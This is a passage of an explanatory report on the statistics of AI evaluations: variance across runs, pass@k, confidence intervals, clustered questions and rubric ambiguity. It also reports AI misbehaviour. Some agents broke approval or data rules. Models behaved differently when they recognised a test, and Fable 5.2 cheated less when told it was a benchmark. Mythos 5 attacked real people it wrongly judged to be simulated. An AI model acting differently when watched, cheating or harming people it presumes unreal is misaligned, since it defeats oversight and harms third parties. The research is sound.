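Some evaluations also simulate the people an agent deals with, and those simulated people vary from run to run. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) places an agent in a simulated workplace where language models play its colleagues. Fixed code controls when the colleagues act, and the evaluators discard any run in which the scripted events did not happen as written. Graders can add variation too. In *MM-ToolSandBox*, a 2026 test of agents that work with images, regrading the same recorded attempts changed scores about as much as rerunning the agents did.

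Outcomes also vary with the user and setting, and repeating the same questions doesn't reveal this variation. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested models on 507 office and customer-service tasks from five kinds of business. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 32.09% of attempts overall, but in 68.62% at retail tasks and 8.30% at car insurance tasks. Users also phrase the same request differently, and *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) measures that effect by rewording prompts without changing their meaning. The health developer could do the same, and could report separate scores for different groups of users.

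### Splitting the variance

To see how much repetition helps, the developer needs to separate differences between questions from differences between answers to the same question. With $K$ answers to each question, the earlier formula for a score becomes

$$s_{ij} = m_i + e_{ij},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the score of answer $j$ to question $i$, $m_i$ is again the question's long-run average and $e_{ij}$ is the departure from it. Two quantities summarise the variation:

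- $B$, the *between-item variance*, is the variance of $m_i$ across questions. It is large when some questions are much harder for the assistant than others.
- $W$, the *within-item variance*, is the variance of $e_{ij}$ for a single question, averaged over all questions. It is large when the assistant often gives both good and bad answers to the same question.

Averaging $K$ independent answers to a question divides the within-item part by $K$ and leaves the between-item part alone, so the variance of a question's average score is $B + W/K$. Averaging over $n$ independently chosen questions divides all of that by $n$:

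$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{B + W/K}{n}.$$

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives this result for language models, and *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) derives it for agents.

When every answer is a pass or a fail, $m_i$ is the probability of a pass and the variance of one answer is $m_i(1-m_i)$. Writing $\mu$ for the average of $m_i$ and $E$ for an average over questions,

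$$W = \mu - E[m_i^2], \qquad B = E[m_i^2] - \mu^2, \qquad B + W = \mu(1-\mu).$$

In the health example, the total is $0.84 \times 0.16 = 0.1344$. One run gives only this total, but a second run lets the developer estimate its two parts. Two answers to question $i$ get different marks with probability $2m_i(1-m_i)$, so the developer can estimate $W$ as half the share of questions whose result changes between runs. If 40 of the 400 results change, the estimates are $W = 0.05$ and $B = 0.1344 - 0.05 = 0.0844$.

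### What repeated answers buy

The table shows the resulting *standard error*, the typical distance between an estimate and its long-run average. The middle column is for generalized accuracy. The last column is for benchmark accuracy and omits $B$ because the questions are fixed.

| Answers per question ($K$) | Standard error, all such questions (points) | Standard error, these 400 questions (points) |
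|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.83 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 1.65 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 1.56 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.49 | 0.35 |
| No limit | 1.45 | 0 |

For the developer's claim, which is about all such questions, ten times as many answers would reduce the standard error from 1.83 to 1.49 points, but only new questions could bring it below 1.45. Miller advises against further repeats once $W/K$ is much smaller than $B$. Repetition helps more in his example of questions that range evenly from impossible to certain, where $W$ is twice $B$ and four answers per question halve the variance. In the health example, unlimited answers would reduce the variance by only 37%.

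Treating repeated answers to the same question as independent makes the standard error too small. A developer who collects ten answers to each question and treats them as 4,000 independent results would calculate a standard error of 0.58 points, when the correct figure is 1.49. Milletarì and Kundu show the same mistake in a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each. The average is 48.25% either way, but the standard error is 7.3 points when the calculation groups attempts by task and 2.5 points when it doesn't.

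Repetition is more useful for comparing systems on a fixed set of tasks. In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, the median standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points. They calculate that, with this much variation, each agent needs about nine runs for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point improvement at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed. Tests that require only a single reply may need fewer. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, gives results from three runs of each benchmark, and almost 90% of them varied by less than 1 point. The most variable benchmark had only 100 questions.

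### A precise average can hide an unsteady system

Running the evaluation ten times gives the developer a better estimate of the assistant's average but doesn't make the assistant more consistent. Averages over many tasks can also make a system look more consistent than its users will find it. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on making software run faster, agents' overall scores had standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.9 points across three rounds, but the same agent's results on the same task varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points on average. In *AgentLens* (2026), a coding agent's overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale across five identical runs, but its results on 16 of the 32 test cases changed between runs. It passed 15 of the remaining cases every time and failed one every time.

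A developer worried about variability can either describe it, so that users know what to expect, or change the system to reduce it.

### Two systems that average 80%

Suppose two assistants each give acceptable answers 80% of the time. The *consistent* one fails the same fifth of the questions on every run, while the *erratic* one has a 20% chance of failing each question on each run. They cannot be distinguished from one run, because both have a total variance of 0.16 and a standard error of 2 points on 400 questions. The variance is entirely between questions for the consistent assistant and entirely within questions for the erratic one.

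Two measures separate them. *Pass@k* is the probability of at least one success in $k$ independent tries at the same item, and *pass^k* is the probability that all $k$ succeed. For an item with success probability $m_i$,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-m_i)^k, \qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = m_i^k,$$

and the evaluator averages each over the items.

| Tries | Consistent: at least one success | Consistent: all succeed | Erratic: at least one success | Erratic: all succeed |
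|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 80% | 80% | 99.2% | 51.2% |
| 5 | 80% | 80% | 99.97% | 32.8% |

These are the two extremes, so for any system that averages 80%, the chance of success in all $k$ tries lies between $0.8^k$ and 80%. The health assistant is close to the consistent end. With two tries, it passes both times on 79% of questions and at least once on 89%. Squaring its 84% average would give 70.6% for passing both times, which is too low because the questions are not equally hard.

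Which of the two 80% assistants is better depends on the purpose. Trying again helps users of the erratic one, provided they can recognise a good answer. It never helps users of the consistent one, but its developer can look for what the failed questions have in common and send such questions to a person. Pass@k suits work where each attempt can be checked, such as code with reliable tests, while pass^k suits work where a single failure does damage. In one *CoworkerBench* task, an agent working for a television station must not offer an advertiser a new slot before the sales manager approves it. The best agent obeyed in one run and made the offer too early in the other two. It later tried to withdraw one of the offers, but the advertiser had already received it.

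To estimate these measures from $N$ attempts with $c$ successes, Milletarì and Kundu use

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\binom{N-c}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}, \qquad \widehat{\text{pass\textasciicircum}k} = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}.$$

The second formula is the share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts in which every attempt succeeded. With eight successes in ten attempts and $k=3$, it gives $56/120$, or 46.7%. The simpler calculation $(8/10)^3$ gives 51.2% and overstates reliability on average.

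Recent results fall between the two extremes, often with a wide gap between the measures:

| Evaluation and system | Tries | Average | At least one success | All succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CoworkerBench*, GPT-6.2 Astra (Barres and colleagues) | 3 | 68.2% | 84.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Devstral-2 (Bjarnason and colleagues) | 5 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified, DeepSWE-preview (Bjarnason and colleagues) | 5 | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
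| Thinkingbox, Qwen3.8-27B (Li and colleagues) | 20 | 51.7% | 89.4% | 10.9% |

Rows with different numbers of tries are not comparable, because succeeding in all $k$ tries gets harder as $k$ grows. *SWE Atlas* (2026), another test of coding agents, also found a large gap. Its scores were two to three times lower when agents had to succeed in all three tries than when they had to succeed in at least one.

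On Thinkingbox, the benchmark that Li and colleagues built, two real systems also had similar averages. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.3% of attempts and Kimi-K3 in 57.4%. Solving the variance formula with their standard errors (2.03 and 1.55 points), $n=507$ and $K=20$ gives a within-item variance of about 15% of the total for GPT-6 Astra and slightly over half for Kimi-K3. GPT-6 Astra therefore tends to fail the same tasks each time, while Kimi-K3 succeeds on many tasks only some of the time. Kimi-K3 succeeded in all 20 attempts on only 17.6% of tasks.

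A model that is steady on one kind of task may be unsteady on another. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analysis, GLM-5.3-Flash was unreliable on tasks in the "stop" category and steadier on those in the "go" category, while Claude Sonnet 5 showed the opposite pattern. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes measuring whether an agent's steps and costs stay similar from run to run, as well as whether it passes or fails consistently. When scores have more than two levels, the developer can report the worst result for each question as well as the average.

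### Changing the system

Lowering the temperature to make a system steadier can also change its average performance. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview's success rate with one of the scaffolds fell from 31.4% at the recommended temperature to 20.4% at zero. Devstral-2 showed no significant difference.

Miller shows that lowering the temperature can fail to improve the estimate even when the average stays the same. His example uses true-or-false questions on which the model's chance of being right ranges evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature zero the model always gives its more likely answer, so every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below becomes 0. $W$ falls from 1/6 to zero, but $B$ rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance is unchanged, and repeating the questions can no longer reduce any of it. He therefore advises against lowering the temperature just to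 reduce noise.

Developers can also remove the variation that comes from rounding. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that their order no longer depends on the number of requests, and all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test, the improved version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown of about 34% in its own software. Repeatable replies help with debugging, but a wrong reply will also repeat on every run.

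Another approach is to make several attempts and keep the best. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, with 52 runs for each of six pairings of agent and model. Identical runs varied so much that a comparison based on three runs of each pairing ranked the weaker one higher 28% to 44% of the time. Choosing the best of three attempts reliably gave a better program than a single attempt. But ten of the 312 runs broke the rules on using data, including the seven with the highest scores, so the selection worked only after the researchers had rejected those ten runs. The health developer has no comparable automatic test of which answer is best.

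Training can make a system more consistent too. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B further, using success on business tasks as the reward, and its average on Thinkingbox rose from 51.7% to 60.8%. Milletarì and Kundu compared the two versions and found that both solved almost the same share of tasks at least once in 20 tries. The training seems mainly to have made the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve some of the time.

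## Limited evidence: too few cases, or the wrong ones

Repeating the 400 questions cannot show how the assistant would handle questions that were not in the test. Adding more questions of the same kind will help if the developer asked too few. But if the 400 are unlike the questions that users ask, adding more like them will only make the developer more confident in a wrong figure.

### The standard error of a percentage

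With one answer to each of $n$ questions, the variance of the score is $p(1-p)/n$, where $p$ is the share of all such questions that the assistant passes. The standard error is the square root:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The developer doesn't know $p$, so they use the observed score in its place. For a score of 84% on 400 questions, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.84 \times 0.16/400} = 0.0183$, or 1.83 percentage points.

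Under the central limit theorem (CLT), the averages of many independent results follow a bell-shaped normal curve, and 95% of that curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. The usual 95% confidence interval is therefore the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which here is 80.4% to 87.6%. The 95% means that if the developer repeated the evaluation many times with new questions, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true share.

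With 800 questions and the same score, the standard error would be 1.30 points and the interval would be 81.5% to 86.5%. Doubling the number of questions cuts the error by less than a third, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of $n$. Halving the error takes 1,600 questions.

### Small tests and perfect scores

The normal curve is a poor approximation for small tests. Many tests are small. AIME has 15 problems per paper, and MLE-Bench has 75 data-science competitions. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions on systems whose true accuracy they knew, and counted how often each type of interval contained the true value. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. Intervals from the bootstrap, which resamples the observed results, were also too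 narrow.

The usual confidence interval fails when a system passes every case or none. The estimated variance is then zero, so the interval has no width, which would wrongly imply that a system with 20 passes out of 20 never fails.

Bowyer and colleagues discuss three replacements. The Wilson interval contains every value of $p$ that satisfies

$$|\bar{s}-p| \le 1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n},$$

so it uses the standard error that each candidate value would imply, not the one implied by the observed score. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact probabilities and guarantees at least 95% coverage, but is usually wider than necessary. A simple Bayesian interval starts by treating all values of $p$ as equally likely. After $S$ passes in $n$ questions, the updated distribution is $\text{Beta}(1+S,\,1+n-S)$, and the interval is its middle 95%. For a test of 20 questions the four methods give these results:

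| Method | 17 of 20 passed | 20 of 20 passed |
|---|---|---|
| Usual interval | 69.4% to 100.6% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 64.0% to 94.8% | 83.9% to 100% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 62.1% to 96.8% | 83.2% to 100% |
| Bayesian, all values equally likely at first | 63.7% to 94.6% | 83.9% to 99.9% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval. They accept the usual interval for tests with thousands of independent questions, so they disagree with Miller, whose advice relies on the central limit theorem, mostly about how often evaluators have such tests. Since the alternatives take one line of code and do no worse on large tests, evaluators have little reason not to use them. For the health assistant, the Wilson interval is 80.1% to 87.3%, which barely supports the claim of at least 80%.

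Safety tests often end with no failures at all. Suppose the developer asks 300 questions designed to draw out a dangerous dose, and the assistant never recommends one. If its true failure rate on such questions is $p$, the chance of 300 clean results in a row is $(1-p)^{300}$. The upper 95% limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099.$$

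If an assistant answers 300 test questions without a failure, the test rules out failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower rates. This upper limit is roughly $3/n$, where $n$ is the number of questions answered without a failure. At a 1% failure rate, an assistant that receives 100,000 such questions a month could still give 1,000 dangerous answers. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the developer would need about 3,000 questions without a failure.

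### Comparing two versions, and planning the size of a test

Suppose a new version of the assistant passes 352 of the same 400 questions, or 88%. If the two scores came from separate sets of questions, their variances would add, and the standard error of the 4-point difference would be 2.45 points. The interval would run from −0.8 to 8.8 points, so the new version might be no better.

But both versions answered the same questions, and a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. Miller therefore recommends computing the difference on each question first. The squared standard error of the average difference is then

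$$\text{SE}_{\text{diff}}^2 = \frac{V_A+V_B-2C}{n},$$

where $V_A$ and $V_B$ are the variances of the two versions' results across questions, and $C$ is the covariance of those results, which is positive when the versions tend to pass and fail the same questions. Say both pass 322 questions and both fail 34, while the new version alone passes 30 and the old one alone passes 14. Only the 44 questions on which they differ affect the comparison. The standard error falls to 1.65 points and the interval becomes 0.8 to 7.2 points, which is evidence of an improvement. The gain costs nothing except keeping the result for every question.

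An evaluator can also use the formula in reverse, to choose the size of a test before running it. Miller gives the number of questions needed to detect a true difference $\delta$ between two systems as

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,\big(\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K_A+\sigma_B^2/K_B\big)}{\delta^2}.$$

Here $\omega^2$ is the variance across questions of the difference between the systems' long-run averages, and the two $\sigma^2/K$ terms are the run-to-run variance left after averaging $K$ answers per question. $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96 at the 5% significance level, and $z_\beta$ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

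In his example, Miller sets $\omega^2$ to 1/9, ignores run-to-run variation and finds that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions. He derives 1/9 by assuming that the systems' averages on individual questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.5, but 1/9 requires a correlation of one third. With a correlation of 0.5, $\omega^2$ is 1/12 and the number of questions needed falls to 727. His rule of thumb that a new evaluation should have at least 1,000 questions is still reasonable for differences of this size.

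In the health example, the per-question differences between the two versions have a variance of about 0.11, so the developer would need about 530 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point improvement, and about 2,150 for a 2-point one. For the original claim, if the true share is 84%, a 400-question test has slightly less than a 60% chance of producing an interval wholly above 80%. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 660 questions.

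### Questions that come in groups

All of these formulas assume independent questions. Many benchmarks break the assumption by asking several questions about one passage, or by translating one question into many languages. A system that misreads the passage may then get all of its questions wrong together. Miller corrects for this by adding a term for every pair of questions in the same group $c$:

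$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}^2 = \text{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}(s_{i,c}-\bar{s})(s_{j,c}-\bar{s}).$$

Two results on questions about the same passage add to the variance when both are above average or both are below. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, correcting for shared passages raised the standard error for an Anthropic model from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On RACE-H, another reading test, the correction raised the standard error by only about a tenth.

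Survey statisticians use a simpler formula when the groups are of equal size. With $m$ questions per group and a correlation $\rho$ between results in the same group, clustering multiplies the variance by the *design effect*,

$$\text{deff} = 1+(m-1)\rho,$$

and $n$ questions are worth only $n/\text{deff}$ independent ones. If the developer had written ten variants on each of 40 complaints, a correlation of 0.2 would reduce the 400 questions to the equivalent of 143. The interval would widen to 78% to 90%, and the claim would fail.

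Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test with this structure. Language models control a simulated humanoid robot in ten tasks, such as playing a melody on a toy piano or loading a washing machine. A model practises each task five times and keeps only the notes and code it has written. It then attempts each task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and details, starting each one from a copy of the same files. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes.

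If the 100 episodes were independent, the standard error would be 4.9 points. But episodes of one task require the same skills and share the notes from a single practice session, so one bad note can spoil all ten. Assuming a within-task correlation of 0.3, the design effect is $1+9\times0.3 = 3.7$, and the 100 episodes give about as much information as 27 independent ones. The standard error rises to 9.4 points, and the interval widens from 51%–71% to 43%–79%.

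The assumed correlation of 0.3 is not extreme. Artificial Analysis reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect on the piano, the abacus and the conveyor, and that no model got any laundry into the machine. No matter how Astra's other 31 successes were divided among the remaining six tasks, the estimated correlation is at least 0.33. Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43 episodes. To find out whether the 18-point gap between the two models would hold on other tasks, an evaluator should pair their results task by task.

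*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how clustering affects the spread of scores on GSM-Symbolic, a mathematics benchmark that creates variants of school problems from templates. Qiu had one small model answer every problem many times, then drew 1,000 different tests of 100 problems. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates with ten variants each. The usual confidence intervals were about equally wide in both cases, so only 51% of those from the clustered tests contained the true score.

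Other groupings matter much less. SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from 12 code repositories, and in Qiu's data the correlation within a repository was only about 0.04. Even so, a test of 40 tasks, 20 from each of two repositories, gave only about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random, because the effect of a weak correlation grows with the number of tasks per repository.

An evaluator with very few groups cannot estimate from the test itself how much correlation within groups adds to the uncertainty. Clustered methods compare groups, and when all 40 tasks came from one repository, Qiu found that intervals from resampling whole repositories never contained the true score. He instead estimated the correlation from other results. Using ten earlier submissions to SWE-bench, he predicted the increase in spread for a typical new submission to within 3%, provided that the test included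 at least two repositories. On the mathematics problems, he estimated the correlation from 15 other questions and multiplied the width of the usual interval by the square root of the resulting design effect, which brought coverage back to between 93% and 98%.

Clustering also weakens the evidence from a test with no failures. If the developer's 300 dose questions were ten rewordings of each of 30 scenarios, and the assistant always handled rewordings of the same scenario alike, the 300 questions would count as only 30 trials. The upper limit on the failure rate would then be 9.5% instead of 1%.

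### These tasks, or tasks like them

Two standard errors are defensible for the humanoid, depending on what the evaluator wants to estimate. An evaluator who wants to know how often GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds on these ten tasks can treat the tasks as fixed. Differences between tasks then add no uncertainty, and the standard error is at most 3.9 points, though that leaves out what another practice session might have changed. The standard error is 9.4 points if the ten tasks are treated as a sample and used to estimate success on household and industrial tasks in general. Keller and colleagues draw this distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy.

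The NIST report estimates generalized accuracy in several ways, including with a *generalized linear mixed model*. In its simplest form, a model of this type describes the probability $p_{ij}$ that system $j$ passes item $i$ by

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = a_j + b_i,$$

where $a_j$ is the ability of the system and $b_i$ the easiness of the item. It treats the $b_i$ as random draws, usually from a normal distribution, and the spread of that distribution shows how much the score would change with other items. Keller and colleagues point out that the method also yields an estimate of each item's difficulty and a breakdown of the variance by source. In return, the evaluator has to accept an assumption about how difficulty is distributed, which a plain average does not require.

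Neither method can establish that the items are a fair sample. Artificial Analysis chose its ten tasks to cover four groups of skills rather than drawing them at random from all the work a robot might do. The 9.4 points apply to that wider range of work only if the ten tasks are typical of it.

### More of the wrong questions

Suppose the developer's test contains 350 routine questions, of which the assistant passes 308 (88%), and 50 about urgent symptoms, of which it passes 28 (56%). Together these make the familiar 336. If urgent symptoms account for 30% of what users ask, the share of acceptable answers in use is

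$$0.7\times0.88 + 0.3\times0.56 = 0.784,$$

which is below 80%. Ten times as many questions in the old proportions would give 84% again, with a much smaller error bar.

Weighting the two groups by their real shares removes this bias if the developer knows the shares. The weighted estimate has a standard error of 2.4 points, up from 1.83, because it relies heavily on only 50 questions about urgent symptoms. Adding 100 more of these would reduce the standard error to 1.7 points, while adding 100 questions in the original mix would reduce it only to 2.2. Weighting cannot correct for kinds of questions that are missing from the test.

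The same effect occurs in real benchmarks. When Qiu chose repositories from SWE-bench at random with equal probability, small repositories carried more weight than they do in the full set of 500 tasks, and the average score came out 3 to 4 points too low. Adjusting for task difficulty removed most of the bias.

Leaked questions cause a bias in the other direction. If a benchmark gets into a model's training data, the model may have memorised answers that it could not have worked out. Suppose 100 of the 400 health questions had leaked and the assistant passed all 100. It would have passed 236 of the other 300, or 78.7%. Adding questions from the same leaked source would not lower the score towards that figure.

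Removing exact copies may not be enough, as Qiu found in his own study. He split the mathematics templates into one set for estimating the correlation and another for checking it, with no template in both. But GSM-Symbolic derives templates at several levels of difficulty from the same original questions, and most of the questions behind the first set were also behind the second. When he redid the split and kept templates from the same original question together, his main results hardly changed.

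The reliable way to prevent leakage is to keep the questions from developers. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme that tests models on datasets hidden from the models' developers. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, outside researchers can contribute original datasets, and the agency runs the leading models on them. A secret dataset can still be unrepresentative, however.

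### Systems that recognise a test

A test may contain the right questions and still mislead if the system behaves differently because it is a test. Leading models can often recognise one. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, placed four models in simulated jobs at an AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research. They found that models could tell tests from real use when prompted to do so. (AISI is the UK government's AI Security Institute.)

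Telling a model that it is being tested can affect one model much more than another. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment built to tempt it into cheating. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in 7% when the prompt included a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, so its low rate in obvious traps could be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

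In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. They compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use, where an agent on a long task meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test. Telling a model that it was under evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose raised its success rate substantially, and telling it an incorrect one lowered it.

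These two results conflict less than they seem to. The line added for Fable 5.2 also revealed roughly what the benchmark measured, so it may have worked by disclosing the test's purpose and not just that it was a test. The models and tasks also differed, and neither study establishes how the next model will behave.

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions against real people who had no part in the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that this happened in nine of 43 runs. The Wilson interval for that rate is 11% to 35%, and it applies only to this set-up, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. A model's own statements that it is or isn't being tested are also weak evidence.

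The institute's October investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

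Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model has written that nothing around it is real. The original incident supports this, since the model acted on that belief when it was false. However, their replays were themselves simulations, so running more of them would not show how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

### Evidence from other sources

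In the example with too few urgent questions, 4,000 questions in the old mix would have a standard error of only 0.6 points but a bias of 5.6 points. A random sample of 100 questions from real users would have a standard error of 4.1 points and no such bias. The random sample is better evidence because its expected squared error is lower.

Adding new sources of tasks is often the easiest way to improve an evaluation. In Qiu's mathematics data, a problem from an unused template was far more useful than another variant of an old one. If a system can recognize that it is being tested, developers can make scenarios more realistic or observe the system in use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes monitoring during training and deployment, simulated deployment, and audits in which testers search for failures, alongside fixed sets of test questions. Hsu and Arnesen report that OpenAI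 has started to directly track the gap between tests and real use.

Field data can also reveal effects that test questions don't cover. NIST's ARIA programme adds red teaming and field tests with human users to ordinary model testing. An official quoted in GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* says these methods can uncover good and bad effects that nobody knew of in advance. For the health assistant, a field test could show whether people leave out symptoms that a written test question would include, or ignore advice to see a doctor.

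Real conversations have no answer keys, privacy rules may limit who can read them, and serious failures may be too rare to appear. They are also subject to the same sampling error as a test. If the developer compares 100 real questions with the 400 test questions, the gap must be about 11 or 12 points to have an 80% chance of being detected. With 400 real questions, a gap of about 7 points is enough.

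## Ambiguity in questions, instructions and rubrics

Two careful graders can read the developer's rubric differently, and even a large sample of real conversations would not change that. The rubric requires the assistant to "recommend medical care where needed", and 40 of the 336 passes depend on what "where needed" means. All 40 answers concern symptoms that are probably harmless but could turn out to be serious, like the three-day headache, and none mentions a doctor. If "where needed" covers only symptoms that point to danger as described, the 40 answers pass and the score is 84%, which meets the claim of at least 80%. If it covers any symptom that could turn out to be serious, they fail and the score is 296 out of 400, or 74%, which is below the claimed 80%.

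### Kinds of unclear wording and their repairs

People use "ambiguous" for several problems with wording, which need different fixes. The four in the table roughly follow Regan, Colyvan and Burgman's categories of linguistic uncertainty.

| Fault | Example from a health evaluation | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Several meanings | The rubric asks for "the maximum dose", which could be the most to take at once or the most in a day | Choose a sense: "the maximum daily dose" |
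| Vagueness | Chest pain clearly "needs" a doctor and a paper cut clearly doesn't, but a three-day headache is a borderline case | Draw a line, or report the scores for a range of lines |
| Missing context | A user asks whether a drug is safe without saying whether she is pregnant | State the context |
| Missing detail | The rubric requires the answer to "mention side effects" but not which ones or how many | Add the detail |

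When a word has several separate meanings, the evaluator only has to pick one. A vague word has a single meaning with an unclear edge, so looking it up doesn't help. When context is missing, the right answer depends on an unstated fact, even if the wording is clear. An instruction that lacks detail is clear but too general. If it asks for a drug's side effects without saying how many, an answer that names one satisfies it, and so does an answer that lists ten.

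Real test items have the same faults. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) takes an example from AmbigQA, a dataset built from real search queries. The question is which type of rock is most common in the Earth's crust. The answer is granite for the continents and mafic rock, which is dark and rich in iron, for the ocean floor. Adding the word "continental" to the question removes the ambiguity.

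Some items contain an ambiguous word and also leave out the context needed to interpret it. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2024) describes a rater who has to decide whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may take "Cheesehead" as an affectionate name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers football team, while a Dutch rater may know it as a slur from the Second World War. The evaluator can't just pick one of these meanings, because the right one depends on what the speaker meant. The remedy is to state in the item who was speaking and where.

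Any cutoff for a vague term will separate nearly identical cases, such as headaches lasting 71 and 73 hours, but the evaluator can move the cutoff and check how the score changes. In the health example, the claim of at least 80% holds as long as no more than 16 of the 40 disputed answers fail.

A precise rule can still be a poor one. Guerdan and colleagues consider a guideline that counts a comment as derogatory if it contains a word from a fixed list. Every comment then has exactly one correct rating, but a poorly chosen list makes the evaluation misleading. The health developer could likewise require the word "doctor" in every answer. Graders would no longer disagree, but the score would be a poor measure of whether the advice was acceptable.

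### One set of answers, two scores

To find the disputed answers, the developer can write out both readings and have the grader mark all 400 answers under each. The table shows the results with their 95% Wilson intervals, and the intervals for ten times as many questions if the scores stayed the same.

| Reading of "where needed" | Score | Interval, 400 questions | Interval, 4,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
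| Symptoms that point to danger as described | 84% | 80.1% to 87.3% | 82.8% to 85.1% |
| Any symptom that could turn out to be serious | 74% | 69.5% to 78.1% | 72.6% to 75.3% |

The 74% and 84% scores estimate different quantities, so the range between them is not a confidence interval. More questions would narrow the interval around each score, but the scores would stay about 10 points apart. The developer currently knows the size of this gap to within about 3 points either way, and would know it to within 1 point with 4,000 questions.

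The developer has enough data for a fairly firm conclusion on either reading, but still has to decide what the claim means. The developer should decide before seeing the two scores, or else publish both, because anyone who sees the scores first will be tempted to prefer the reading that gives 84%.

A rubric with three unclear phrases, each with two readings, can produce up to eight different scores. If one reading of each phrase is always stricter, the developer can grade once with all the strict readings and once with all the lenient ones, then report the two scores as a range. Some conclusions will hold across the whole range. For example, if a new version of the assistant beats the old one on both gradings, the developer can choose between them without settling what "where needed" means.

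### Checking a grader when several marks are reasonable

A developer who uses a model grader usually checks it against human ratings. Several physicians rate a sample of answers, and the developer treats the majority rating for each answer as correct (the *gold label*) and picks the grader that matches the gold labels most often. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), this procedure often picked the wrong grader when raters could reasonably give an item more than one rating.

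The problem starts with the *forced choice*, in which a rater has to select one option even if two seem reasonable. The alternative is to ask for a *response set*, meaning every option that the rater considers reasonable. For a pass-or-fail mark, let $\theta_{\text{pass}}$, $\theta_{\text{fail}}$ and $\theta_{\text{both}}$ be the shares of raters who would accept only a pass, only a fail, or either. Let $f$ be the chance that a rater who would accept either picks "pass" when forced to choose. The forced-choice ratings are then

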